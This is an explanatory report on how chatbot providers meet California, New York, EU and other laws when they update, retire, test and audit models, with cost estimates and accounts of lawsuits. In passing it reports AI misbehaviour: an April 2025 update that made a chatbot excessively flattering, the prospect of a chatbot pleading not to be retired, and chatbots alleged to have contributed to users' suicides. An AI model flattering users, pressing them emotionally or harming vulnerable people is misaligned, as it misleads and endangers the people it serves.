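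A staged release protects users only if the provider measures the right thing. OpenAI tried the update on a small group first, but the trial mostly measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. The company also expected the update to be "fairly subtle". Under Adam's Law, an operator that relied on such an expectation would probably have skipped the risk assessment, even though the update caused the excessive flattery that operators must prevent under the act. The legal judgement should therefore depend on how the updated chatbot behaves in tests rather than on what its engineers intended.

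### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others regarded it as a friend or partner and found its replacement cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates demand, because free users could no longer select the model. Users again organised petitions, and some were upset that they would lose a companion the day before Valentine's Day.

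OpenAI had a good safety reason to retire GPT-4o, since GPT-5 had done much better in the company's comparison of answers about suicide and self-harm. Keeping GPT-4o would have left the users most attached to it with weaker safeguards. But some of those users may also have been the least able to cope with losing it suddenly.

Most of the evidence that the retirement hurt people comes from their own accounts. These show that some users were distressed, but not how many or for how long. A provider could learn more by retiring a model for randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart and comparing the number of crisis alerts in each group. Staggering the dates would also spread out the work for its crisis reviewers.

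OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. A companion app should probably give several months and let people export their conversations. It should also offer the new model alongside the old one for a while so that users can get used to it. The chatbot shouldn't plead not to be retired or tell users it will miss them, since that would make the loss worse. With a child in California, such messages would also come close to a claim of emotion that Adam's Law requires operators to prevent.

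Adam's Law doesn't mention retiring models, but replacing a model will usually be a substantial modification. The risk assessment might therefore have to consider whether losing a familiar companion would cause a child severe emotional harm. An operator might argue that the act covers only harm from *using* a chatbot, but that argument is weak if the child's use created the attachment.

### What a recall can achieve

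The provider of a hosted chatbot runs the model on its own servers, so it does not have to find its users the way a car maker must find the owners of recalled cars. It can switch every user to another version within hours, but having a safe version to switch to is difficult.

The European Commission can order model recalls from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on that date. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down immediately. The law that replaced it dropped this "kill switch" requirement, according to Wharton's *SB 53*.

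A developer can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. It can remove the files from its website, ask other hosts to do the same, warn users and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers or even count them. Because releasing open weights is close to irreversible, it requires stricter testing than updating a hosted chatbot.

Businesses that rent a model often choose a fixed version so that its behaviour doesn't change without warning. If the supplier finds a serious fault and withdraws that version, every app that uses it needs a replacement the same day. For a companion app in California, switching to another model would probably be a substantial modification, and there would be no time for the risk assessment. An app company can prepare by testing and assessing a second model. It should also ask for a contract that guarantees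 several months' notice of ordinary retirements and immediate notice of safety withdrawals.

Providers may retire more fixed model versions in 2027. According to the European Commission, models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must meet the rules for general-purpose models by 2 August 2027. Retiring a little-used older model may cost less than writing the documentation those rules require.

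A provider that withdraws a model should keep a copy of the weights, because investigators may need to reproduce a harmful conversation and a court may ask for evidence. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

### Changing a service that people pay for

Subscribers may have bought access to a particular model, so replacing it also raises questions of consumer law. The EU has detailed rules on this in Article 19 of its Digital Content Directive, which member states have applied since 2022. A company may change a continuing digital service beyond what it needs to do to keep the service in line with the contract and the law only if:

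- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the consumer pays nothing extra
- the company informs the consumer clearly

If the change makes the service more than slightly worse to use or access, the consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The company must announce such a change reasonably far in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. A subscriber who paid €240 for a year and leaves after four months would get €160 back. The consumer doesn't have this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

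Under the directive, the effect of a change is assessed objectively, based on the nature and purpose of the service. A subscriber who preferred the old model's humor would probably have a weak claim against a general assistant that now answers more accurately. The subscriber would have a stronger claim against a companion app that advertised a particular personality and then replaced it. An emergency safety fix is easier to defend, because the service must comply with the law anyway.

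Free users can also have these rights. The directive covers people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses that data only to supply the service or meet legal duties. A provider that trains its models on free users' conversations therefore probably owes them the same notice it owes subscribers.

The United States has no general equivalent. If a provider sells a yearly plan by promising access to a named model, but doesn't disclose that it plans to retire the model next month, the omission could be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A change can also be unfair under Section 5. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Orkin, a pest control company that had raised the yearly fees in more than 200,000 contracts after promising to keep them fixed. Most chatbot providers have a stronger position than Orkin because they reserve the right to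 change their models. California also requires clear notice of a material change to the terms of an automatically renewing subscription, with instructions for cancelling. It is uncertain whether a new model changes the "terms" if the price and contract stay the same, but providers can email subscribers a notice at almost no cost.

### What repeated testing and delay cost

Suppose the example provider releases one update a week. Of the 52 updates a year, 40 are routine, ten are substantial and two are new base models. A routine update gets a short run of 3,000 test conversations. A substantial one gets a full round of tests with clinicians and takes two weeks longer to release. Each new base model needs three rounds over six weeks. The table uses the testing prices from earlier and assumed revenue gains of 2% for each base model and 0.2% for each substantial update.

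| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Tests of 40 routine updates at $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Tests of ten substantial updates at $200,000 | $2 million |
| Tests of two base models at $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Four release engineers at $250,000 | $1 million |
| Legal records, four hours per update at $200 an hour | $42,000 |
| Revenue lost through delay | $3.2 million |
| Total | $7.7 million |

That is about 1.3% of revenue, and delay accounts for two-fifths of it. Treating the 40 routine updates as substantial would add $7.8 million in testing costs alone, so the provider has a strong reason to call an update minor when it is unclear whether it is substantial.

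A provider can save money more honestly by combining several changes into one monthly release and testing them together. Engineers would take longer to find the cause of a fault, and urgent fixes would still need a faster route. But testing the complete release can catch problems that appear only when the changes interact, as they did in April 2025.

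## Audits, penalties and lawsuits

A provider writes its own risk assessments, picks its own tests and decides which updates are substantial. California will soon require some providers to let an outside auditor check this work. If a child is harmed, a court may examine it too.

### The child safety audit

Adam's Law, as published on GovBuddy, requires an operator that admits children to have an independent auditor check its existing companion chatbots by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. A chatbot that launches later needs an audit before its release. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots.

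An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the operator a reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased. The act doesn't specify whether to measure the risk before or after adding safeguards. For example, letting a chatbot remember conversations for a year might increase the risk by itself but not when combined with a new filter, so an operator could reasonably claim that it needs no audit.

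The auditor may see all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, but the act lets the operator restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on site. The act doesn't expressly give the auditor access to the running chatbot or to staff. The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies, its safeguards, the tests of those safeguards and any material departures from the act. It must also assess whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

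| Recipient | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The full report, which it keeps for the chatbot's life plus five years | When the auditor finishes |
| Attorney general | A summary that a company officer attests is accurate | Within 30 business days |
| Attorney general, on request "for cause" | The full report, with redactions for trade secrets and privacy | Within 30 business days of the request |
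| Public | A high-level summary on the operator's website | Within 90 days |

The attorney general may therefore have to rely on the operator's own summary to find cause to request a report, though complaints from the public could also provide cause. The June 2026 draft was much stricter, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. It required yearly audits, with every full report going to the attorney general, and gave researchers access to anonymised audit data.

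Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt. The act includes no reason for the exemption, but startups had objected to the bill's costs. An audit that takes 2,000 hours at $300 an hour costs $600,000, which is 0.1% of the example provider's yearly revenue but more than a small startup could easily pay. But revenue is a poor measure of risk. A companion app with $50 million in revenue may have more emotionally dependent teenage users than a much larger assistant that mostly helps with spreadsheets.

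### Which version of the audit section applies

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section. The second applies if AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the first applies otherwise. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The bill sets no effective date, so under California's general rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the second version applies. AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to register until 2029, but a California statute can take effect before its duties begin.

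The second version leaves out the first's detailed rules on auditors' independence and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence rules, but they apply only to registered auditors, and nobody has to register before 1 January 2029. The first audits are due by the same day, so auditors will do most of them in 2028, when the only safeguard in Adam's Law will be its definition of an audit, which requires an "independent third-party auditor".

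The first version would have barred an auditor from having a financial interest in the operator or charging a fee that depended on the result. Operators can still put both prohibitions in their contracts. The state could also open the registry early. Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track AB 1405, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

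### Registered auditors and verification bodies

Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts audits of an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 2029. Auditors submit their certifications and a description of their procedures. The agency publishes this information without endorsing any auditor, and auditors don't have to pass a competence test to register.

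A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a filter it designed for the company. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An individual auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit but can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft required a 12-month wait. The requirement to disclose any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access may be the most useful rule, because if a company withholds its logs, the audit report has to say so.

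A second law, SB 813, requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary, and no company has to hire one of these organisations. A provider that wants a credible child safety audit could still choose an auditor with both the registration and the designation.

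From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires a separate yearly audit of whether large frontier developers comply with the rules on their safety frameworks. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, and state officials receive the same copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the original.

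### Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access before any law required it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

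| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety audit, California | Documentation reasonably necessary for the audit | External auditor that the operator pays; AB 1405's rules from 2029 | The operator publishes a high-level summary |
| Frontier audit, Illinois | All necessary materials | Third party that the developer retains, with independence rules | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
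| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can't veto reports | METR reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The voluntary arrangements give assessors more freedom to publish than California's audit does, and METR also has much broader access at Anthropic. But no law stops either company from ending the arrangements, and they probably reveal little about child safety, since METR is best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

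Few people are qualified to do these audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. One contributor to their report has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. Strict rules on auditors' past employment protect their independence but further reduce the number of people who can do the work.

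### What an audit can establish

An auditor can check a fixed setting with a small sample. Suppose the auditor examines 60 randomly chosen accounts belonging to minors in California and finds push notifications turned off in all of them. If the setting were wrong on 5% of accounts, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the setting is wrong on fewer than 5% of accounts.

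Sixty conversations are far too few to test for a harmful reply that occurs once in 10,000. The auditor could instead rerun some of the provider's own tests. The chatbot's replies will differ from run to run, so the auditor has to compare failure rates. If the provider reported six failures in 30,000 conversations, an auditor who reruns 3,000 should expect 0.6 failures. Five or more would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 reruns, so they would suggest that the provider's grader missed failures or that the chatbot had changed. A rerun with no failures would rule out only rates above one in 1,000, five times the rate the provider reported.

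Audit results also go out of date quickly. At one update a week, the example provider releases 104 updates between audits, including 20 substantial ones and four new base models. An audit can establish that the provider had a sound process for testing those updates, but not how a version released a year later will behave.

### California's proposals for mandatory standards

On 18 November 2026 Newsom's administration published recommendations that go much further. They are proposals, and the legislature and the next governor, who takes office in January 2027, would have to turn them into law. According to the Governor of California's announcement, they would:

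- replace companies' own baselines with state standards that all AI companies must follow
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- expand incident reporting and require verified plans for shutting a model down
- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor

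State standards would address a weakness of SB 53, which holds a company to thresholds it sets for itself. They could also give auditors a firmer benchmark than the company's own policies.

An emergency shutdown would also stop every app that pays to use the model, including apps that people in crisis are using. An app company without a backup model ready would need at least a page of helpline numbers that works without any model.

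### What a violation could cost

From 1 July 2027, when most duties under Adam's Law begin, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A court could award far less.

| Violation at the example provider | Affected children | Maximum if negligent | Maximum if intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push notifications left on for all Californian minors | 50,000 | $250 million | $750 million |
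| Push notifications left on for 5% of them | 2,500 | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
| A failure that affects one child | 1 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The penalty for the first intentional violation exceeds the provider's yearly revenue of $600 million. If the provider also left the chatbot's memory feature on for all users, a prosecutor could count a second violation and double the total.

The penalty depends on how many children a violation affected, not how badly it hurt them. Unwanted notifications could therefore cost $250 million, while a failure that contributed to one child's death might cost $5,000. The act doesn't define "affected", and the penalty could vary widely depending on its meaning. If a self-harm filter is inadequate, the affected children might be only those who saw a harmful reply or every child who used the chatbot without a proper filter.

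Frontier-model penalties are small by comparison. DLA Piper gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in all three states, and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Under Articles 99 and 101 of the EU AI Act, fines for breaking the transparency or model rules can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For the example provider, 3% is $18 million.

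### Who can sue under California's chatbot laws

The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can enforce Adam's Law. A local prosecutor's office keeps the penalties it wins, which gives it a financial reason to bring cases. Among public prosecutors, only the attorney general can use the law to get an order requiring an operator to change its product.

A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. They can recover actual damages and lawyers' fees and ask for a court order. The June draft also allowed punitive damages, but the legislature removed them. The claim must concern the crisis protocol, the children's safeguards and default settings, the notice that the chatbot is AI, or the fourteen behaviours that operators must take reasonable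 measures to prevent. Families can't sue under the act over a skipped risk assessment, misused data or a missed audit.

Suppose a violation contributes to one boy's self-harm and his family pays $80,000 for hospital care. The family could recover the full amount, while a prosecutor could seek only $5,000 for the same negligent violation. If 50,000 children receive notifications they shouldn't have, few could prove harm, so only a prosecutor has much reason to sue.

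Adults can't use Adam's Law, but SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation of its rules sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his family argues that ChatGPT was a defective product that didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). This is a strict product liability claim, so the family has to prove that the defect contributed to his death, but not that OpenAI was careless.

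OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is to blame for Raine's suicide. In a filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It added that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). None appears to have reached a verdict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them, based on one side's motion. Five of those eight concern deaths. Three of the people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, so protections that apply only to children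 wouldn't have covered them.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more families or individuals sued in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and that their lawyers expect these cases to join the group. One case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father described his son's conversations with ChatGPT in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Adam's Law protects users in California, so it would probably not have covered a boy in Lebanon. Ordinary liability law may still give his family a claim against a Californian company.

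OpenAI has also failed to stop a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The family can continue the case, but this doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

In 2025, the court in *Garcia*, a Florida case against Character.AI, let claims of negligence and failure to warn proceed, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. Character.AI later settled. The settlement terms don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they required the company to change its product.

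The eight state suits of October 2026 share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own court. Counting Florida's earlier suit, nine courts will consider similar claims and could reach different results. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and the states even cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

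The states want courts to order safeguards, but none appears to have ordered changes to ChatGPT yet. The closest precedent is the New Mexico order against Meta over its safeguards for teenagers. Such an order can be stricter than a statute because a judge can specify a change and punish the company for not making it.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the company that develops it as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a user can't claim just for being upset by a chatbot's reply.

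Proving a defect in a language model would be very difficult without help, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible case. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

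If a defective model causes harm through another company's app, the injured person can generally sue both the app company and the model's supplier. Neither can exclude this liability in its terms of service. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce.

The starting date is hard to apply to chatbots because providers update them often. A chatbot launched in 2025 falls under the older directive at first, but replacing its base model in January 2027 might make it a new product. A provider would be unwise to rely on the original launch date after such an update.

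### Whether compliance protects a company in court

Compliance helps a company in court but rarely decides a case. The duties in Adam's Law add to those in other laws, so meeting them is no defence under those other laws. SB 813 makes an audit under one of its recognised standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find that a careful company would have done more.

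Violating a statute hurts a company's case more than complying with one helps it. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court can treat violating a safety law as proof or strong evidence of negligence. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, four coordinated OpenAI cases use this doctrine. The EU directive's presumption of defect has a similar effect.

A company might cite its chatbot's crisis referrals in its defence, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. If ChatGPT recommended help 100 times, that supports OpenAI's claim that it tried to protect Raine. But a jury could ask why the chatbot continued the same conversation after the tenth referral. In a strict liability claim, the main question is how safe the product was, so evidence of the company's effort carries less weight.

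Good records are most useful when a prosecutor has to prove negligence or intent. For a violation that reached all 50,000 Californian minors at the example provider, the maximum penalties for negligence and intent differ by $500 million. A provider that found a fault in testing, fixed it and kept the results can use them to argue that any remaining failure was neither careless nor deliberate. If it ignored the fault, the results would help the prosecutor.

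## Meeting many laws with one product, and the total cost

A provider usually runs one chatbot for all its users, but many governments can fine or sue it. It can apply the strictest rule to everyone, vary the chatbot by location, or stop offering a feature or the whole product in some places.

### Three ways to handle different laws

| Measure | Strictest rule for everyone | Different rules by location | Withdrawal |
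|---|---|---|---|
| Session limits | California's one hour per session and two hours a day for every minor | Limits only for minors in California | No minors in California |
| Age checks | A method that New York permits, for every user | Device signal first in California, a permitted method in New York | No "unsafe" features in New York, so no age check there |
| AI reminders | A notice at the start and every three hours, for every user | The three-hour notice only in New York, periodic notices for children in California | No unprompted questions about emotions, which takes the chatbot outside New York's Article 47 |

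Reminders cost almost nothing, so the example provider might as well show them to everyone. If session limits drove away a tenth of the affected minors, they would cost $3 million a year nationally but $300,000 in California alone. Excluding California's minors entirely would also cost $3 million a year. At 50 cents each, face checks would cost $5 million for all 10 million users but $300,000 for New York alone, assuming 600,000 users live there. A sensible provider would therefore apply some measures nationally and others only in the states that require them.

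No state has the strictest rule on everything. California limits how long children can use a chatbot, and New York limits what the chatbot may say to them. If a provider applied both limits nationwide, a teenager in Ohio would be restricted to an hour at a time with a chatbot that doesn't express opinions, even though neither state's law applies there.

Companies have used all three approaches. In 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT users, not just those in one state. ChatGPT's teen version now varies by location, with memory on by default in most places but not all. Character.AI withdrew from a whole age group when it announced its ban on under-18s. The maker of Ash, the mental health chatbot, stopped offering it in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy in August 2025. The same month, the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi rather than check the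 age of everyone there, but it later complied with narrower age-check laws in South Dakota and Wyoming.

### Where location data fails

California's chatbot laws protect users "in the state", which most naturally means people who are there at the time. The easiest evidence of location to get is the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. But a teenager in Fresno can use a virtual private network to appear to be in Nevada. Mobile networks also route traffic through other states, so Bluesky's block on Mississippi shut out some people who weren't there. A phone's GPS is more accurate, but users can refuse to share it. A billing address may belong to a parent in another state.

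Suppose IP addresses wrongly place 5% of the example provider's Californian minors outside the state. Then 2,500 children would not get the limits the law requires, and the maximum penalty for negligence would be $12.5 million. Applying the limits only to Californians saves $2.7 million a year, so the penalties from poor location data could exceed the savings. The provider can reduce this risk by applying California's rules whenever any evidence suggests a user is in California, though some children in Nevada would then get limits they don't legally need.

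### Whether any of the laws conflict

Two laws conflict outright only if obeying one means breaking the other. Most differences between chatbot laws don't create such a conflict, because a provider can obey both by following the stricter rule.

If an age check is inconclusive, New York presumes the user is an adult, but California's draft rules don't. A provider can still apply the children's protections to such users in both states, because New York's presumption doesn't require it to treat anyone as an adult. A device signal for "18 and over" will often be enough in California but probably not in New York, which accepts users' own word only when they say they are minors. The provider can add a second check in New York.

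The rules on memory come closer to conflicting. California lets a chatbot remember that a child talked about self-harm last week, while New York bars it from using that disclosure. California permits this memory but doesn't require it, so a provider can obey both laws by leaving it out, though the chatbot will then have less information about a child in danger.

The hardest case would arise if a girl in California triggered a crisis alert, moved to Madrid and asked the provider to erase her conversations. Under the GDPR, the three-year retention duty in Adam's Law isn't a valid reason to refuse, so the provider would have to argue that it needs the conversations for legal claims. If a court rejected that argument, the provider couldn't comply with both laws.

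### Dividing the work by contract

When an app company rents its model, each side has information that the other needs.

| Work | What the supplier needs from the app company | What the app company needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Children's protections | The user's age bracket and state with each request | A model version or setting tested for minors |
| Safety tests | The app's instructions and memory design | Methods and results for the exact model version |
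| Updates | A list of the versions the app depends on | Advance notice and a description of each change |
| Incidents | The harmful conversation and what happened to the user | Whether other apps had the same fault |
| EU duties | The app's intended uses | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits |

The supplier can't apply a state's rules without the app company's data, because requests reach it from the app's server rather than the user's phone. The app company can't recognise a rare fault on its own. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million conversations, an app with 500,000 conversations a week will see one every two weeks on average, which looks like bad luck. A supplier with 1,000 such customers could see 500 a week, but only if the customers report these replies or let it keep logs.

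A contract can divide the work and cost of compliance, but the operator keeps any duty that a statute places on it. If the supplier's fault leads to a penalty, the state collects from the app company, which must then seek repayment from the supplier. Suppose a small app has 250 minors in California, pays its supplier $200,000 a year, and has a contract that caps claims at one year's fees. The maximum penalty for one negligent violation would be $1.25 million, of which the app company could recover at most $200,000. A small customer usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, so its best protection may be to choose a supplier that already publishes useful test results.

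### Published cost estimates

No published study appears to estimate the total cost of these laws to a chatbot provider. The existing figures each cover a single measure, and most come from organizations with a stake in the result.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) considers only the state's costs. It calls the attorney general's cost of writing rules "significant" and the cost of yearly reports "major", without giving amounts or a method. The committee assessed the April version of the bill, which had heavier audit duties than the final law. It didn't know how many operators California has, and cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an April analysis of a parallel bill, doesn't estimate operators' costs either and only repeats the startups'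 complaint about disproportionate costs.

The California Department of Justice estimated that age checks would cost the operators with the most users an average of $82,707 in the first year. The department proposed the rules, so it has some incentive to estimate low.

Industry groups have the opposite interest. Trade associations wrote in a letter of 14 April 2026 (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026) that companies audited under European laws such as the Digital Services Act had spent "millions of dollars" on outside fees. They didn't name any companies or show how they calculated the figure. It is plausible for the very large platforms that must be audited under the Digital Services Act, but it is a poor guide to a small chatbot company's costs. The associations also welcomed California's use of the device age signal because it saves businesses from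 building a second system. That point is more persuasive because the associations oppose the bill.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission calculated this by multiplying the time each task takes by typical wages. It was defending its own proposal, and the estimate predates ChatGPT and excludes most chatbots.

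### A first-year budget for the example provider

The budget below adds up the costs of the separate measures, in millions of dollars. Every figure depends on assumptions, and the last column lists the main ones.

| Work | Fixed | Grows with users | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and releases | 4.44 | 0 | 52 updates a year, 12 of them with full tests |
| Age checks | 0 | 0.43 | A cent per prediction; 380,000 appeals |
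| Children's protections | 1.25 | 0.71 | Ten engineers for six months; 30% of minors link a parent |
| Notices and marketing claims | 0.29 | 0 | 200 claims reviewed a year |
| Crisis detection and review | 0 | 8.08 | A classifier checks every reply; 36 reviewers |
| Records | 1.08 | 0.11 | 30-day retention; one lawsuit |
| Incidents | 0.15 | 2.53 | 2,000 signals a week |
| State-by-state settings | 0.70 | 0 | Two engineers; 1,000 lawyer hours at $200 |
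| Total | 7.91 | 11.86 | |

The total cost is about $19.8 million, or 3.3% of revenue. This excludes audits, which begin later, and lost sales, which could add $6 million to $9 million if updates take longer, some wrongly flagged adults leave, and the time limits drive away a tenth of the affected minors. The law doesn't require all of this spending. Reviewing only alerts about Californian minors would take one reviewer instead of 36 and save $2.8 million.

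Crisis detection is the largest cost because a classifier runs on a billion replies a week. Checking only users' messages, or using a cheaper model for the first pass, could save more than any change to the notices or records. The provider would need to measure how many people in danger the cheaper design missed.

### The same laws at a ten-person startup

Suppose a startup runs a companion app on a rented model, allows minors, and has 50,000 weekly users and $3 million in revenue. The example provider's fixed costs alone are more than twice that revenue, so the startup needs a much smaller compliance programme.

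| Work | Yearly cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $50,000 | Four runs of 3,000 conversations at $5,000; 200 clinician hours at $150 |
| Building and maintaining controls | $125,000 | Half of one engineer's time |
| Legal advice | $60,000 | 150 hours from an outside firm at $400 |
| Age-check vendor | $10,000 | Set-up fee |
| Costs that grow with users | $59,000 | $1.19 per user, as at the example provider |
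| Total | $304,000 | |

The startup would spend about 10% of its revenue, three times the example provider's share, and get weaker evidence. If it found no failures in 3,000 conversations, it could show only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, not below one in 10,000. It would probably also pay more per check than a large customer.

Excluding minors might not save money. If it halved the cost of the first three items, the startup would save $117,500, but face checks for all its users would cost $25,000. It would also lose $150,000 in revenue if minors made up 5% of its users. It might still exclude them to avoid the penalties, since a $1.25 million penalty for a single violation would equal 42% of its yearly revenue.

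### Whether the laws favour large companies

These budgets support the startups' complaint. A test suite or a parental control costs about the same to build for 50,000 users as for 10 million, and large companies can spread that cost over more users. Ambrose adds that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance, and each new state adds legal work that is no smaller for a small company.

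Large companies can also help write the rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots in early 2026. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes", and its sponsors paused it. California's legislature then built on the measure's framework.

But the most expensive duties already exempt small companies. The startup trains no frontier model, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or report critical safety incidents to a state. It won't need a child safety audit until 2032 at the earliest. The device signal is almost free, and a supplier could offer a tested teen setting to thousands of apps. States could reduce the remaining fixed costs by publishing a common set of test conversations and a template for a crisis protocol.

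An exemption from the children's protections themselves would be much harder to justify, because a small company's chatbot is no safer for a lonely teenager. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. By that measure, the example provider's programme would justify its cost if it prevented two deaths a year, and the startup's would if it prevented one in about 40 years. Nobody has shown that the measures save that many lives, but the comparison suggests that 10% of a startup's revenue isn't obviously too much to spend.

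### Federal plans to override state laws

A federal law could shrink these budgets by pre-empting (overriding) state laws. Congress had not passed such a law by the end of November 2026.

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order on 11 December 2025. The order created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the White House said it wouldn't target laws that protect consumers and children. On 1 July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as implicitly overridden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to do this.

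It isn't clear whether the administration has challenged a state AI law in court. Broadband Breakfast mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the June report on ABC News found no sign that the White House had taken such action against any state's AI law. Colorado rewrote the act in May, before any court ruled.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. It would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, along with California's rules on disclosing training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state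 laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, called this a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms.

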